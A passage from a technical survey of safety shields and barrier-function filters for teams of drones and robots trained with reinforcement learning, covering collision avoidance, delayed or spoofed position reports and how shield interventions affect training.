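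Raju and colleagues give each robot its own shield, which they call an enforcer. Robots close enough to communicate form a group and share their next few moves. If two robots would be in the same cell at the same time, the one with lower priority searches for a new path.

In their example, a blue robot in column 4, row 2 of a grid wants to move three cells left, and a green robot in column 2, row 4 wants to move three cells down. Both would reach column 2, row 2 after two steps. Blue has lower priority, so its enforcer searches for a route that never puts it in the same cell as green at the same time. It finds "left, up, left, left, down", which takes five steps instead of three and passes behind green.

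If no such route exists, the robot takes any single safe step. If no step is safe, it finds the shortest path to a free cell, and the robots on that path each move one cell along it to make room. Any robot except the one with the highest priority may have to move aside. In one simulation, nine robots filled a 3-by-3 block, and the one in the middle got out this way.

With fixed priorities, the same robot might have to give way forever. To prevent this, a robot that reaches its destination drops in priority below the robots it has met that are still travelling, so every robot eventually gets top priority. Raju and colleagues prove that a robot arrives within n²ℓ steps, where n is the number of robots and ℓ is the number of moves they share. For 60 robots sharing ten moves, the bound is 36,000 steps, which guarantees that no robot waits forever but is too loose to be much use for estimating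 delivery times.

The proofs assume that a robot can always stay where it is and that blocking any one link between cells never cuts the map in two. The six-cell corridor fails the second condition, and blue and orange would still be stuck there.

The computing time grows at most with the square of the number of robots and doesn't depend on the size of the map. These are the times for a 50-by-50 grid and ten shared moves:

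| Robots | Best case | Worst case, when every robot must replan in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 40 | 1.6 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 60 | 1.7 seconds | 102 seconds |

These teams are far larger than central synthesis can handle, but the proofs assume that replanning takes no time. At two moves per second, ten shared moves cover only five seconds of flight, so in the worst case the whole group would have to hover for well over a minute while it replans.

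The basic collision rule also misses head-on swaps. A test with eight simulated robots used a stricter rule that kept them at least two cells apart, which prevents swaps.

### Checking that every robot can still stop

Model predictive shielding checks whether a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover, would still work after the learned action, but it doesn't plan a new path. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends the idea to teams of robots.

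At each step, the software simulates one step of the learned policies, followed by braking until every robot has stopped. If no robot hits anything in the simulation, the team carries out the learned actions. Otherwise, the robots that would crash switch to braking, and the software repeats the check because a braking robot may get in another's way.

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, fly in single file towards a wall at 6 m/s. Each can brake at 4 m/s² and receives a new command every half second. A is 7 metres from the wall, B is 2 metres behind A, and C is 5 metres behind B. All three policies command the drones to hold their speed.

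1. If all three hold for half a second and then brake, each travels 7.5 metres, so A hits the wall. A must brake now.
2. If A brakes now, it stops after 4.5 metres. B would still travel 7.5 metres and hit A, so B must brake too.
3. If A and B brake now, C can hold its speed for another half second and still stop 2 metres behind B. C keeps its learned action.

Treating the team as one robot would have made all three brake. Finding the largest set of robots that can keep their learned actions could require checking all 2ⁿ combinations for n robots, or 1,024 for ten. The step-by-step method needs at most n + 1 checks, or 11 for ten robots, though it may brake more robots than necessary.

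The safety proof shows that if braking works from the current state, braking all the robots will always be an option, because the software allows another action only if braking will still work afterwards. This avoids a problem with dynamic shields, whose look-ahead could end with the robots still moving and no safe action left.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar tested teams of three and four simulated robots among three or four obstacles. With four robots and four obstacles, the unshielded robots stayed safe less than half the time, although their training had included a collision penalty. The shielded robots never collided. They reached their goals far more often than robots that all had to brake together, in many cases ten times as often. Shielded teams of three reached their goals nearly as often as unshielded teams, but shielded teams of four did so much less often than unshielded ones.

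The proof assumes an exact model without random disturbances, so wind would require extra margin. The check is also conservative, because it rejects states where swerving would work but braking wouldn't. Aircraft that can't hover could use a holding circle as their backup.

### A barrier function for two drones

Both methods so far choose between whole manoeuvres. A safety filter can make smaller corrections, and many filters use a barrier function. This is a function B of the state s that is zero or positive in a safe set of states and negative outside it. If f(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes under command a, the filter allows only commands for which

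∇B(s) · f(s, a) + γB(s) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate of change of B, and γ is a positive constant. B can fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero. At zero it cannot fall at all, so the drone never leaves the safe set.

For two drones whose policies propose commands p₁ and p₂, the filter finds the commands a₁ and a₂ that minimise

‖a₁ − p₁‖² + ‖a₂ − p₂‖²

while meeting the barrier condition. Each drone solves the same problem and carries out its own part of the answer.

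Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 6 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and must stay 1 metre apart. At distance D and closing speed w, they need w²/16 metres to stop, so B = D − 1 − w²/16. With γ = 1 per second, the condition requires them to brake by a combined 8(1 − B/w) m/s². If both policies want to hold their speed, the filter gives these commands:

| Distance | B | Braking by each drone |
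|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 12 | none |
| 16 m | 6 | 2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 4 m/s² |

An automaton shield with three actions could only command full braking or none. A larger γ delays the correction and makes it more abrupt. With γ = 2, the drones could hold their speed until they were 16 metres apart.

Finding B is harder when vehicles can turn. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) computes B from the greatest separation that two vehicles can still guarantee if they cooperate. For a pair of air taxis, whose relative state has five variables, this took less than an hour on a graphics processor before the flight. The same function works for every pair of identical air taxis.

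### When three drones can't all be satisfied

A third drone can make a violation inevitable even when every pair is safe. Suppose the two drones above are 10.5 metres apart in a narrow passage, and a third hovers halfway between them. The outer two need 10 metres to stop 1 metre apart, so that pair is safe. Each outer drone is also safe with the middle one, because the middle drone could back away from it. But it can't back away from both. When the outer drones stop, they will be only 1.5 metres apart, and the middle one needs 2 metres between them.

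Researchers call such a region of states a leaky corner, and it can also occur in open airspace. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that started in a state where every pair was safe. All three tried to avoid each other but still came too close. An exact barrier for all three would need nine variables, which is too many to compute on a grid.

Choi and colleagues therefore try to keep the vehicles out of leaky corners. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which one vehicle can stay clear of another no matter what the other does. For Crazyflies that must stay 0.5 metres apart, this range is 1 metre. If a vehicle has at most one neighbour within the range, those two can cooperate while the others keep clear of them.

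Their system has three layers:

- A learned policy steers the vehicle. During training, it receives a penalty when two or more others are within the conflict range and approaching.
- A second module picks the neighbour with the lowest B, which is the most urgent one.
- The filter corrects the command for that neighbour alone.

Filtering for only the most urgent neighbour avoids contradictory constraints but ignores all other drones at that moment. If drone 1's most urgent neighbour is drone 2, and drone 2's is drone 3, drone 2 may respond to drone 3 and not make the manoeuvre that drone 1's filter relies on. The proof covers only pairs of drones. Even the "at most one neighbour" condition protects a drone only from its own conflicts, since its neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with each other.

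The layered system had no near-collisions in 25 runs with eight simulated drones. Drones were too close in 8.8% of the recorded data with a simpler hand-designed barrier, and in 9.1% with a barrier learned without a model. In a flight test, three Crazyflies passed through two shared waypoints and reached their landing sites in 13 seconds. When the policy had been trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone from reaching its first waypoint on time. That drone had to go round again, and the flight took 25 seconds.

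The air taxis were harder to protect because they can't stop. When eight merged into one corridor, vehicles using the layered system were too close in 0.021% of the data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without safety measures. When 16 met at a crossing, the figures were almost the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%. The layered system was still much faster in both cases.

### Proofs that depend on something learned

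Neural networks can learn barriers that take several neighbours into account. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) represents the team as a graph that links nearby robots. It proves that a team is safe if there is a function that meets the barrier condition. The trained network is only a candidate for that function, because training reduces violations on sampled states but doesn't show that the network meets the condition everywhere.

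*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) adds a proof that a single graph barrier can keep a team of any size safe. The method can also use laser scans instead of reported positions. In hardware tests, drones in a swarm swapped places and docked on a moving target without colliding. These results make the method attractive for large teams, but they are evidence only for the situations tested. Proving that the trained network is safe would require checking the barrier condition over all the states it might encounter.

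In *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility* (Taye, Valenti and colleagues, 2023), each aircraft uses a few simulations to predict where its neighbours could go, and a shield removes actions that lead into those areas. The predictions are correct only with high probability. The paper includes a theorem that an aircraft can always choose a safe action, but the proof assumes that one exists. Several neighbours can together leave an aircraft with no safe action, in which case the shield allows emergency manoeuvres with roll commands of up to 180 degrees.

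In the tests, all the aircraft had to cross the same central area:

| Aircraft | Near misses per run, no shield | Near misses per run, with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 9.96 | 2.12 |

The shield clearly helped, and each decision took only about 0.22 seconds with 32 aircraft. But two near misses per run are incompatible with the theorem.

### Filters for fast single quadrotors

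For one quadrotor, software can check a whole range of commands at once. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) calculate where the vehicle could go under every available command, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. Because the calculation links each command to the places it could lead, the software can rule out commands that might lead into a forbidden region, then pick the safe command closest to the policy's choice.

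The test used a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to follow a path running partly through a forbidden region. The filter planned half a second ahead and replanned every 0.02 seconds, and the optimisation took 0.004 seconds on average. Without the filter, the quadrotor entered the forbidden region, even with a policy trained with a penalty for entering it. With the filter, it stayed out, whether or not the policy had been trained with the filter.

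The basic guarantee covers only that half second. To extend it, the engineer can require every plan to end with the vehicle stopped in a safe place, as in *MAMPS*. A second test did include a planned stop, using a three-dimensional quadrotor in 100 tunnels full of boxes. The filter changed the command in 88% of steps, so it determined much of the flight.

Barrier filters are faster still. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, used one with a policy that flies from a depth camera and sends thrust and attitude commands 100 times a second. Their barrier is B = d² − r², where d is the distance to the nearest visible obstacle point and r is the safety radius. A command changes the drone's acceleration, which affects d only through the velocity, so the condition includes the second derivative of B:

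B″ + α₁B′ + α₀B ≥ 0,

where α₁ and α₀ are positive constants that the engineers tuned by trial. Each correction took 0.09 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.4. The table shows how often the drone reached its goal without a collision in unfamiliar simulated scenes.

| Target speed | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
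| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

In some failures, especially at 3 m/s, the drone probably got stuck. But the filter can't guarantee safety at high speed. It uses only the nearest visible point, and its optimisation doesn't limit acceleration, so it may command more than the motors can deliver. In a simulation with dense moving obstacles, only 64% of flights succeeded, mainly because some obstacles approached from outside the camera's view. On a real quadrotor, the system flew through a forest at up to 7.5 m/s. In the most cluttered indoor course, it completed eight of ten flights at 7 m/s.

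A filter can also act on torque, close to the motors. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) limits roll and pitch to 60 degrees and makes the drone settle after a disturbance. In simulation, it kept the drone within these limits on the path used for training and cut the average sideways error from 15.7 to 6.9 cm. When the drone started far from the path, it rolled to almost 100 degrees. The optimisation always found a solution, so it probably left out the cause, such as motor limits or errors in its one-step prediction. Cesareo and colleagues don't report how long each correction takes, but the filter was light enough to run for 4,096 simulated drones at once. The filter doesn't check position, so the drone still needs protection from hitting walls and other aircraft.

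### What automata shields do better

In-flight methods handle larger teams and faster commands than automata shields, and filters avoid the rounding errors of a grid. In-flight methods are weak at enforcing rules that depend on past or future events.

A barrier for the zone that closes on short notice applies only once the zone has closed. By then the drone may be inside or too close to stop, in which case B is already negative and the guarantee no longer holds. An automaton shield avoids this because its game includes the closure notice. A filter could do the same if its state included the notice and the time since it arrived, but computing the barrier would then mean solving much the same game in continuous form.

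Solving a game also lets the engineer find conflicts between rules before the flight, such as the one involving the depot and the school yard. With a filter, that conflict would not appear until the drone was stranded at the depot.

A planner can handle the mission rules before take-off, so that drones only have to avoid each other in flight. In *Learning-'N-Flying* (Rodionova, Pant and colleagues, 2021), each drone plans a path that satisfies its own temporal logic rules, including deadlines and no-fly zones. The planner also computes a tube around the path within which the drone still satisfies the rules. If drones must stay 2 metres apart, each tube needs a radius of at least 1 metre, so that two drones whose paths cross can move to opposite sides.

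When two drones detect a future conflict, a neural network decides how they should pass each other, and a controller adjusts their paths within the tubes. This takes about 10 milliseconds. For three or more drones, the software narrows the tubes so that it can resolve the conflicts one pair at a time. The worst failure rate in simulation was below 1%, which is good for such a fast method but too high for it to replace a last-resort shield. A closure that wasn't in the original rules would also require a new plan.

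An automaton shield can similarly choose cells twice a second while a filter corrects the commands in between. The engineer then has to include the filter's detours in the abstraction, or a drone that swerves around a teammate may end up in a closed zone.

### What the robots must see, send and obey

| Method | What must each robot see? | Who communicates, and when? | Who must obey? | How does the cost grow? |
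|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time path correction | Its own position, plus the positions and next moves of its group | Everyone in the group, whenever plans or membership change | Every robot in the group, including those that must make room | With the square of the group size, in flight |
| Model predictive shielding | Its own state; the shield needs the state of every robot and obstacle | All robots with the shield, at every step | Every robot | At most n + 1 simulations per step, each checking every pair |
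| Layered barrier filter | The relative position and velocity of every neighbour in range | Neighbours, at every step, to share states and proposed commands | Both drones in a pair | One calculation per pair of vehicle types before flight, then with the number of neighbours |
| Learned graph barrier | Nearby robots and obstacles | Neighbours, unless onboard sensors supply the same information | Every robot | With the number of neighbours, after one round of training |
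| Predicted reachable areas | Its neighbours' states and how they can move | Aircraft broadcast their states at every step, unless radar supplies them | Each aircraft follows its own shield | From 0.03 seconds per decision for 2 aircraft to 0.22 for 32 |
| Paths with tubes | Its own position and tube, plus the planned path of any drone in range | Drones in range, to compare plans and agree on a manoeuvre | Both drones in a conflict | With the number of conflicting pairs, at about 10 milliseconds each |

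## Late, missing or false position reports

Every team design covered so far needs the positions of the other robots, which robots that never communicate get from their sensors. The proofs assume that these positions are current and correct. Late, missing and false reports need different remedies. A robot can still use a late report to calculate bounds on where a neighbour could be. If reports stop, those bounds widen until the next one arrives. If a report is false, the neighbour may be outside the bounds calculated from it.

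### Planning from an old observation

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models the delay as part of the safety game. If observations arrive δ steps late, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions sent since. It permits a new action only if that action is safe in every state the drone might have reached by now, and if staying safe will still be possible when later observations are just as late.

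A delay would not matter in the first corridor, because the drone's motion there involves no chance and its current state follows exactly from the old state and the recorded actions. Delay matters when the environment can change the state in the meantime. For example, gusts can push the drone inspecting a fence by at most one cell per step. If the drone was observed in cell 3 one step ago and has held position since, it is now in cell 2 or 3. The shield must block a move closer to the fence, which would be safe from cell 3 but not from cell 2. After two steps of holding, the drone could be in cell 1, so the only safe action is to move away.

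One way to solve the delayed game is to add the last δ actions to the state, but with three actions this triples the number of states for every step of delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead solve the game without delay first, discard the losing states, then solve it for a delay of one step, and so on. This works because a state that is losing under a short delay is also losing under a longer one.

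The tests of the shields used the driving simulator CARLA and a grid world, not drones. In one CARLA scenario, two cars approached a crossing. The model for this scenario had about 1.1 million states and used time steps of 0.5 seconds. In the grid world, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it.

| Delay in steps | Synthesis, two cars | Synthesis, car and pedestrian | Interventions in 2,000 grid steps | Treasures collected |
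|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 0.8 s | 90.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 13 s | 9 s | 107.5 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 48 s | 34 s | 114.1 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 167 s | 119 s | 122.0 | 26.8 |

The interventions show that the shield became less permissive, although the study doesn't count permitted actions. With a three-step delay, the shield intervened about a third more often, and the robot collected over a third fewer treasures. The car braked earlier and for longer, often in response to manoeuvres the other car never made. No car crashed in the tested scenarios. In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no safe action left because of rounding in the model.

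The guarantee covers a known worst-case delay. *CALF* (2026) notes that adding recent actions to the state works for small, fixed delays but fails when delays vary or messages get lost. If the delay varies but stays below a known maximum, a drone can make it constant by holding each early message until it is as old as that maximum. This keeps the proof valid, but the drone acts on older data than it needs to.

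### Where a neighbour could be now

A drone knows its own recent actions but not its neighbour's. Suppose a neighbour's report is 0.4 seconds old. If the drone knows only that the neighbour flies at 10 m/s or less, the neighbour may be anywhere within 4 metres of the reported position. If the report also includes velocity, and the neighbour accelerates at no more than 4 m/s², the drone can predict the neighbour's position by assuming constant velocity. The true position is then within ½ × 4 × 0.4² = 0.32 metres of the prediction. Including the three velocity components therefore makes the radius of possible positions 12.5 times smaller.

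The shield must also allow for an error in the speed. In 0.4 seconds, a neighbour that reported approaching at 6 m/s could have sped up to 7.6 m/s. It would then need 7.2 metres to stop instead of 4.5. Together with the position error of 0.32 metres, this adds about 3 metres to the gap the shield has to keep, so allowing only for the position error would be dangerous.

Two drones that share whole planned paths may also commit to conflicting paths before either hears from the other. In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023), each drone publishes its new path but keeps flying the old one during a "delay check", and drops the new path if a conflicting one arrives in that time. The check has to last at least as long as the longest delay. The planner found collision-free paths in 100% of cases, against 83% for the next best method of its kind.

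### When messages stop arriving

If a robot can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², its possible positions fill a sphere with a radius of 2 metres after one second without a message and 8 metres after two. *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Book and Bradley, 2026) uses such spheres in a safety filter that keeps each robot a fixed distance outside its teammates' spheres. A robot sends its state when it estimates that a teammate's information about it is too old for the distance between them, and at least every 5 seconds.

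No robots collided in 300 simulated pursuits with 8 to 16 robots. The same filter also prevented all collisions when robots sent messages more often, so the gain was in needing fewer messages. With eight pursuers, each robot sent about 2 messages per second, compared with 70 when every robot reported at every step.

Book and Bradley say that a limit on the age of the data guarantees safety, but their proof also assumes that the filter always finds a suitable command. At their maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the sphere's radius reaches almost 19 metres after 5 seconds, and a robot between several such spheres may have no safe way to move. Their simulated network delivered every message. On a real link, robots would need acknowledgements, because otherwise a robot might assume that its teammate had received an update that never arrived.

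No fixed time limit is certain to hold on a lossy link. If each message has an independent 1% chance of loss, the probability of five losses in a row is 10⁻¹⁰, but a building can block all messages between two drones for as long as it stands between them. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider losses of 90% in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*. At that rate, the average gap lasts ten messages, or 5 seconds at two messages per second.

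Their software predicts the missing messages from earlier ones. With it, teams in the video game StarCraft kept 92.1% of their usual win rate when 90% of messages were lost, compared with 60.1% when they ignored the gaps. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) similarly adds an estimator to already trained policies. These predictions help a policy cooperate, but they can be wrong by any amount. The policy can use them while the shield uses the whole set of possible positions.

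### Shields that track what is possible

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for a single robot that works with such sets from the start. After each action, software lists every state that could follow from any state in the current set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. The shield permits an action only if every set that could result is still winning.

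Suppose orange was last reported in cell 5 of the six-cell corridor. After one missed report it could be anywhere in cells 4 to 6, and after two, anywhere in cells 3 to 6. If blue's camera then shows that cell 3 is empty, orange must be in cells 4 to 6. Looking can therefore help keep the robots safe. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a robot fleeing a faster one could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two of its moves, and the robot scanned.

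The method needs only a model that includes every possible move, without probabilities. Across six simulated tasks, shielded agents never broke the rule during training, while unshielded agents broke it in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes.

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, synthesizing a shield took about 10 minutes for a grid with 101 states and timed out for one with 401. Synthesis for the larger grid took 27 minutes when it was divided into overlapping parts. As with geofences, combining the parts can leave dead ends.

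Missed reports alone produce far fewer sets, because each set depends only on the last report and its age. For a neighbour with 900 states, ages of 0 to 9 steps give 9,000 sets, and camera observations add more.

A set also gives a rare misreading the same weight as a common one. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that this left no safe starting set for a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera. Their shield instead measures how often the camera software misreads each state and tracks a range of probabilities. In their two-state example, the probability of the state in which an action is safe starts between 40% and 60%. One favourable observation raises it to between 54% and 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it permits the action if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 60%.

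As with gusts, the risk adds up over time. A threshold of 95% per step guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, even if the vehicle's motion adds no risk. The version with a proof was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 or 344. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports another drawback of shields that work from camera estimates, which is that the taxiing aircraft sometimes had no permitted action left.

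### Is hovering a safe fallback?

A drone has to start its fallback while there is still room to complete it. Suppose two drones fly towards each other, each at 6 m/s, and each brakes to a hover after T seconds without a message. Together they cover 12T metres before braking and 9 metres while braking. They must therefore be at least 15 metres apart when the last message arrives if they wait half a second, or 33 metres if they wait two seconds.

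Hovering is safe here because both drones do it, but it is much less safe if the other drone keeps moving. Suppose a neighbour was hovering 20 metres away at its last report and can accelerate at 4 m/s² to a top speed of 10 m/s. It could reach the hovering drone 3.25 seconds after that report. From then on, the hovering drone is safe only if the neighbour detects it and goes around.

Hovering can even cause a crash when a teammate relies on the robot to move. With blue in cell 3 of the corridor and orange in cell 4, a central shield may send both a command to move right. If orange misses the message and stays, blue runs into it. To prevent this, the shield must allow only joint actions that remain safe if either robot stays instead. That leaves four of the six safe joint actions, the same four that remained after splitting the shield around (stay, stay), and excludes the two that depend on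 messages arriving.

A drone that lands leaves the traffic above it but may meet another drone on the way down. Descending from 30 metres at 2 m/s takes 15 seconds, and by then a nearby drone that isn't reporting its position could be almost anywhere on a small site. Engineers can avoid such encounters by reserving a landing column or a separate altitude for each drone before the flight.

In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) includes a contingency path in every decision a robot makes. Planes midway between the robots keep these paths apart. The robots need no messages because they all follow the same rules, agreed in advance. Schildbach proves that they never collide and always have a safe plan. Each robot still needs a sensor, because it must know where the others are to place the planes. The rules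 also can't protect a hovering drone from an aircraft that doesn't follow them.

### False reports

All these methods assume that the set contains the true position. If a neighbour reports a position 50 metres from its real one, the set surrounds the wrong place, and the shield may let the drone fly into the neighbour. A wider margin restores the proof only if the engineer can limit how far a reported position may be from the true one. False reports can also block a team without causing a crash, for example by placing a nonexistent drone at the depot.

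Nobody appears to have published a test of a synthesized shield against spoofed positions. The closest work uses safety filters and planners.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) protects a drone whose own sensors may give false readings. It assumes that at most a given number of readings are false, and tries every way of leaving out that many. Whenever the remaining readings fit the drone's recent motion, the filter calculates the position they imply. The command must be safe for every position found this way.

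A real quadrotor flew inside a square geofence with sides of 6 metres. It had two copies of each of four measurements (two positions and two velocities), and the software falsified one copy of one position. An ordinary filter let the quadrotor leave the geofence in three of four kinds of attack. The new filter brought it back inside and kept it there. When the filter found no safe command, the quadrotor stopped.

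The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The second set of measurements duplicated the first, so the two never disagreed by accident. The guarantee also covers only one false measurement out of eight, whereas a false satellite signal could alter several at once. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) adds that small drones typically lack the spare sensors needed for a strong cross-check.

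A system can check position reports from other aircraft with independent sensing instead of trusting them. US rules require drones to broadcast their position over Remote ID, which has neither encryption nor authentication. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) compare the reported position with the strength of the radio signal at other drones. With at least four receivers, a ground station can estimate the sender's true position and mark a region to avoid. They simulated deliveries with one aircraft that reported a false position and made no attempt to avoid others. The table gives the average number of times per run that a drone reporting its true position came within 50 metres of that aircraft.

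| Honest drones | Planner that trusts reports | Planner with signal check | Time the region contained the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 89% |
| 16 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 84% |

The check clearly helped in busy airspace. Webb and colleagues' results contradict their expectation that poor measurements would enlarge the region and so keep the method safe. With four drones, the typical error was 334 metres, but the region's radius was only 82 metres, slightly smaller than with 16 drones. The simulation also raised the alarm automatically after 5 seconds, so it didn't test detection, and it left out packet loss. The planner only penalises entering the region and doesn't forbid it as a shield would.

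A digital signature authenticates a position report by showing who sent it and that nobody has changed it, and a signed time stamp exposes an old report sent again. But neither shows that the position is correct. If an attacker spoofs a drone's satellite receiver, the drone will sign a false position, and a hijacked drone can sign any position.

Plausibility checks compare a report with earlier ones. Allowing for measurement error, the neighbour in the earlier example cannot be more than 0.32 metres from its predicted position after 0.4 seconds. But a false track that stays within the acceleration limit can be 8 metres off after two seconds and still pass the check. The software of Hu and colleagues also compares messages with those of other teammates and treats rejected ones as lost. They trained a separate checker for each of three kinds of tampering, so the software may miss other kinds.

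Several independent observers can restore a firm bound on the position error. If three drones measure a neighbour's position along one axis and at most one is dishonest, the median either is an honest measurement or lies between two, so the shield can use the honest drones' error limit. Two dishonest drones that agree on a false position defeat this method, and tolerating two requires five observers.

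Once a check detects a false report, the team can treat the sender as part of the environment, like any robot that might not follow commands. The shield then needs an independent estimate of the sender's position and much more room around it, so in tight spaces the team has to exclude a suspect robot before it gets close.

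## Training policies under a shield

A shield can protect a drone both during and after training, but its interventions also affect what the policy learns. Most learning algorithms record the state, action, reward and next state at each step. Suppose the drone in the first corridor is in cell 3 at speed 2 and loses 1 point per step. The policy chooses "hold", the shield replaces this with "brake", and the drone moves to (cell 4, speed 1). The reward and next state then result from "brake", although the policy chose "hold".

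If the software records the chosen action instead of the executed one, it stores "hold, −1, (cell 4, speed 1)". This correctly describes the drone and shield together, because the shield always makes the drone brake when the policy chooses "hold" in that state. Without the shield, holding would have taken the drone to cell 5 at speed 2. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the drone and shield together still form a Markov decision process if the shield's corrections stay fixed, so an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one. However, "hold" and "brake" now lead to the same result, so the policy has no reason to learn to brake.

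### What to record after an intervention

Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield executed. In the example, the software would store "brake, −1, (cell 4, speed 1)", which is accurate whether or not the drone has a shield.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing about the rejected action. For example, Q-learning keeps an estimated value for every action in every state. If these values start at 0 and every step gives a reward of -1, the values of the actions the drone carries out soon become negative. "Hold" stays at 0 because the drone never carries it out, so the policy keeps choosing it. Q-learning also values each state by its highest-valued action, so it overestimates the value of cell 3 at speed 2 and of the states that lead there.

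Melcer and colleagues (2022) therefore trained on two records after each intervention, one for the executed action and one for the rejected action with an added penalty of 10. The drone's records would be "brake, −1" and "hold, −11", both leading to (cell 4, speed 1). The value of "hold" then settles exactly 10 points below that of "brake", so the policy learns to brake by itself.

In their 2024 study, Melcer and colleagues stored both records of an intervention for policies without memory. For policies with memory, they stored only one of the two, picked at random with equal probability. The study doesn't explain the difference, but a policy with memory trains on sequences of consecutive steps, and two versions of the same step don't fit into one sequence. With one record per intervention, the policy needs about twice as many interventions to train on the same number of records.

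Masking avoids the mismatch because the policy can choose only safe actions. Suppose a policy in cell 3 at speed 1 assigns probabilities of 20% to braking, 50% to holding speed and 30% to accelerating. The shield forbids accelerating, so the software rescales the other two probabilities to 29% and 71%. Q-learning must also apply the mask when selecting the best action in the next state, or the untested values of forbidden actions will distort its estimates.

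Masking is simple for a team if each robot has its own list of safe actions, as with decentralized shields or the masks in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With a central shield, the robots would still have to agree on a joint action.

The right remedy also depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another controller chose, but on-policy algorithms need records of what the current policy chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm in robotics, compares an action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that chose it. If the shield brakes when the policy gave braking a probability of 1%, recording "brake" as the policy's choice distorts this comparison.

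In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) record the action the policy chose together with the result of the action actually executed when they use on-policy algorithms. They also subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared size of the correction, to discourage actions that need correcting.

| What the software records | Off-policy algorithm | On-policy algorithm |
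|---|---|---|
| Chosen action with the executed action's result | Works while the shield stays on | Works while the shield stays on; a penalty discourages further interventions |
| Executed action only | Works, but rejected actions remain untested | Distorts learning, because the policy didn't choose the action |
| Executed action, plus the rejected one with a penalty | Works, and teaches the policy to avoid the rejected action | Only the second record is suitable |
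| One of these two records at random | Works, and suits policies with memory | Distorts learning whenever the software picks the executed action |
| Action chosen from a masked list | Works if the mask also applies to the next state | Works with the rescaled probabilities |

### Replacement, projection or masking?

Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking for single robots in a benchmark that included a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that replacement performed best. Replacement is also often the easiest to implement.

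Many shields replace an unsafe action with a random safe action or a fixed fallback, neither of which takes the task into account. Jin and colleagues add that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot stuck or oscillating at the edge of the safe region.

Their own shield checks several steps ahead. If the policy's next few actions would lead to an unsafe one, the software simulates short runs with the shield active. It uses these runs to update a temporary copy of the policy's action values, then chooses a safe action based on the updated values. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could find the best path, and the robot coped with changes to its surroundings without retraining. The method needs a model that predicts rewards as well as safety, and the argument that it finds the best path assumes that the surroundings don't change during the run.

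### Who gets the penalty in a team?

Under a central shield, one robot's choice can cause the shield to correct another robot. Suppose blue is in cell 2 of the shared corridor, orange is in cell 4, and both try to enter cell 3. The shield has to stop one of them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalise the robot whose action the shield changes. If the shield always changes orange's action, the penalty is 10, and blue moves right half the time, then orange loses an average of 5 points for trying to move left, even though the move is safe whenever blue stays. Blue is never penalised, so it has no incentive to give way.

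The penalty can go to a robot that did nothing wrong. In the earlier charging-station example, the minimum-cost shield moved a charging drone off the charger because another drone kept trying to land there. The rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues would penalize the drone that was moved.

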